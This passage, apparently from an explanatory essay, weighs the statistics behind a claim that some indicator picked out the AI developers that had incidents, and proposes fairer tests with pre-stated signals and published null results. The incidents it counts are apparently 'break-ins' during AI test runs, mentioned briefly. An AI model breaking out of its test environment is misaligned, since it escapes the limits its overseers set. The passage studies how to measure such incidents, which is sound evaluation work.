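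Even a perfect score would prove little, because an indicator that flagged four of the five developers at random would have a one in five chance of picking exactly the four with incidents. With ten developers, five of which had independent incidents, the chance of picking exactly the right five at random would be 1 in 252. Irregular's fault links four of the developers in this test, so it is weaker evidence than five independent cases would be.

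The next test could be fairer if observers now wrote down their signals, cut-off date and definition of an incident. Developers would also need to look equally hard for incidents. Each could review a known number of test runs, as Anthropic did, and publish the result even if it found nothing. A developer that reported no break-ins in 100,000 runs would then provide the comparison that xAI can't.
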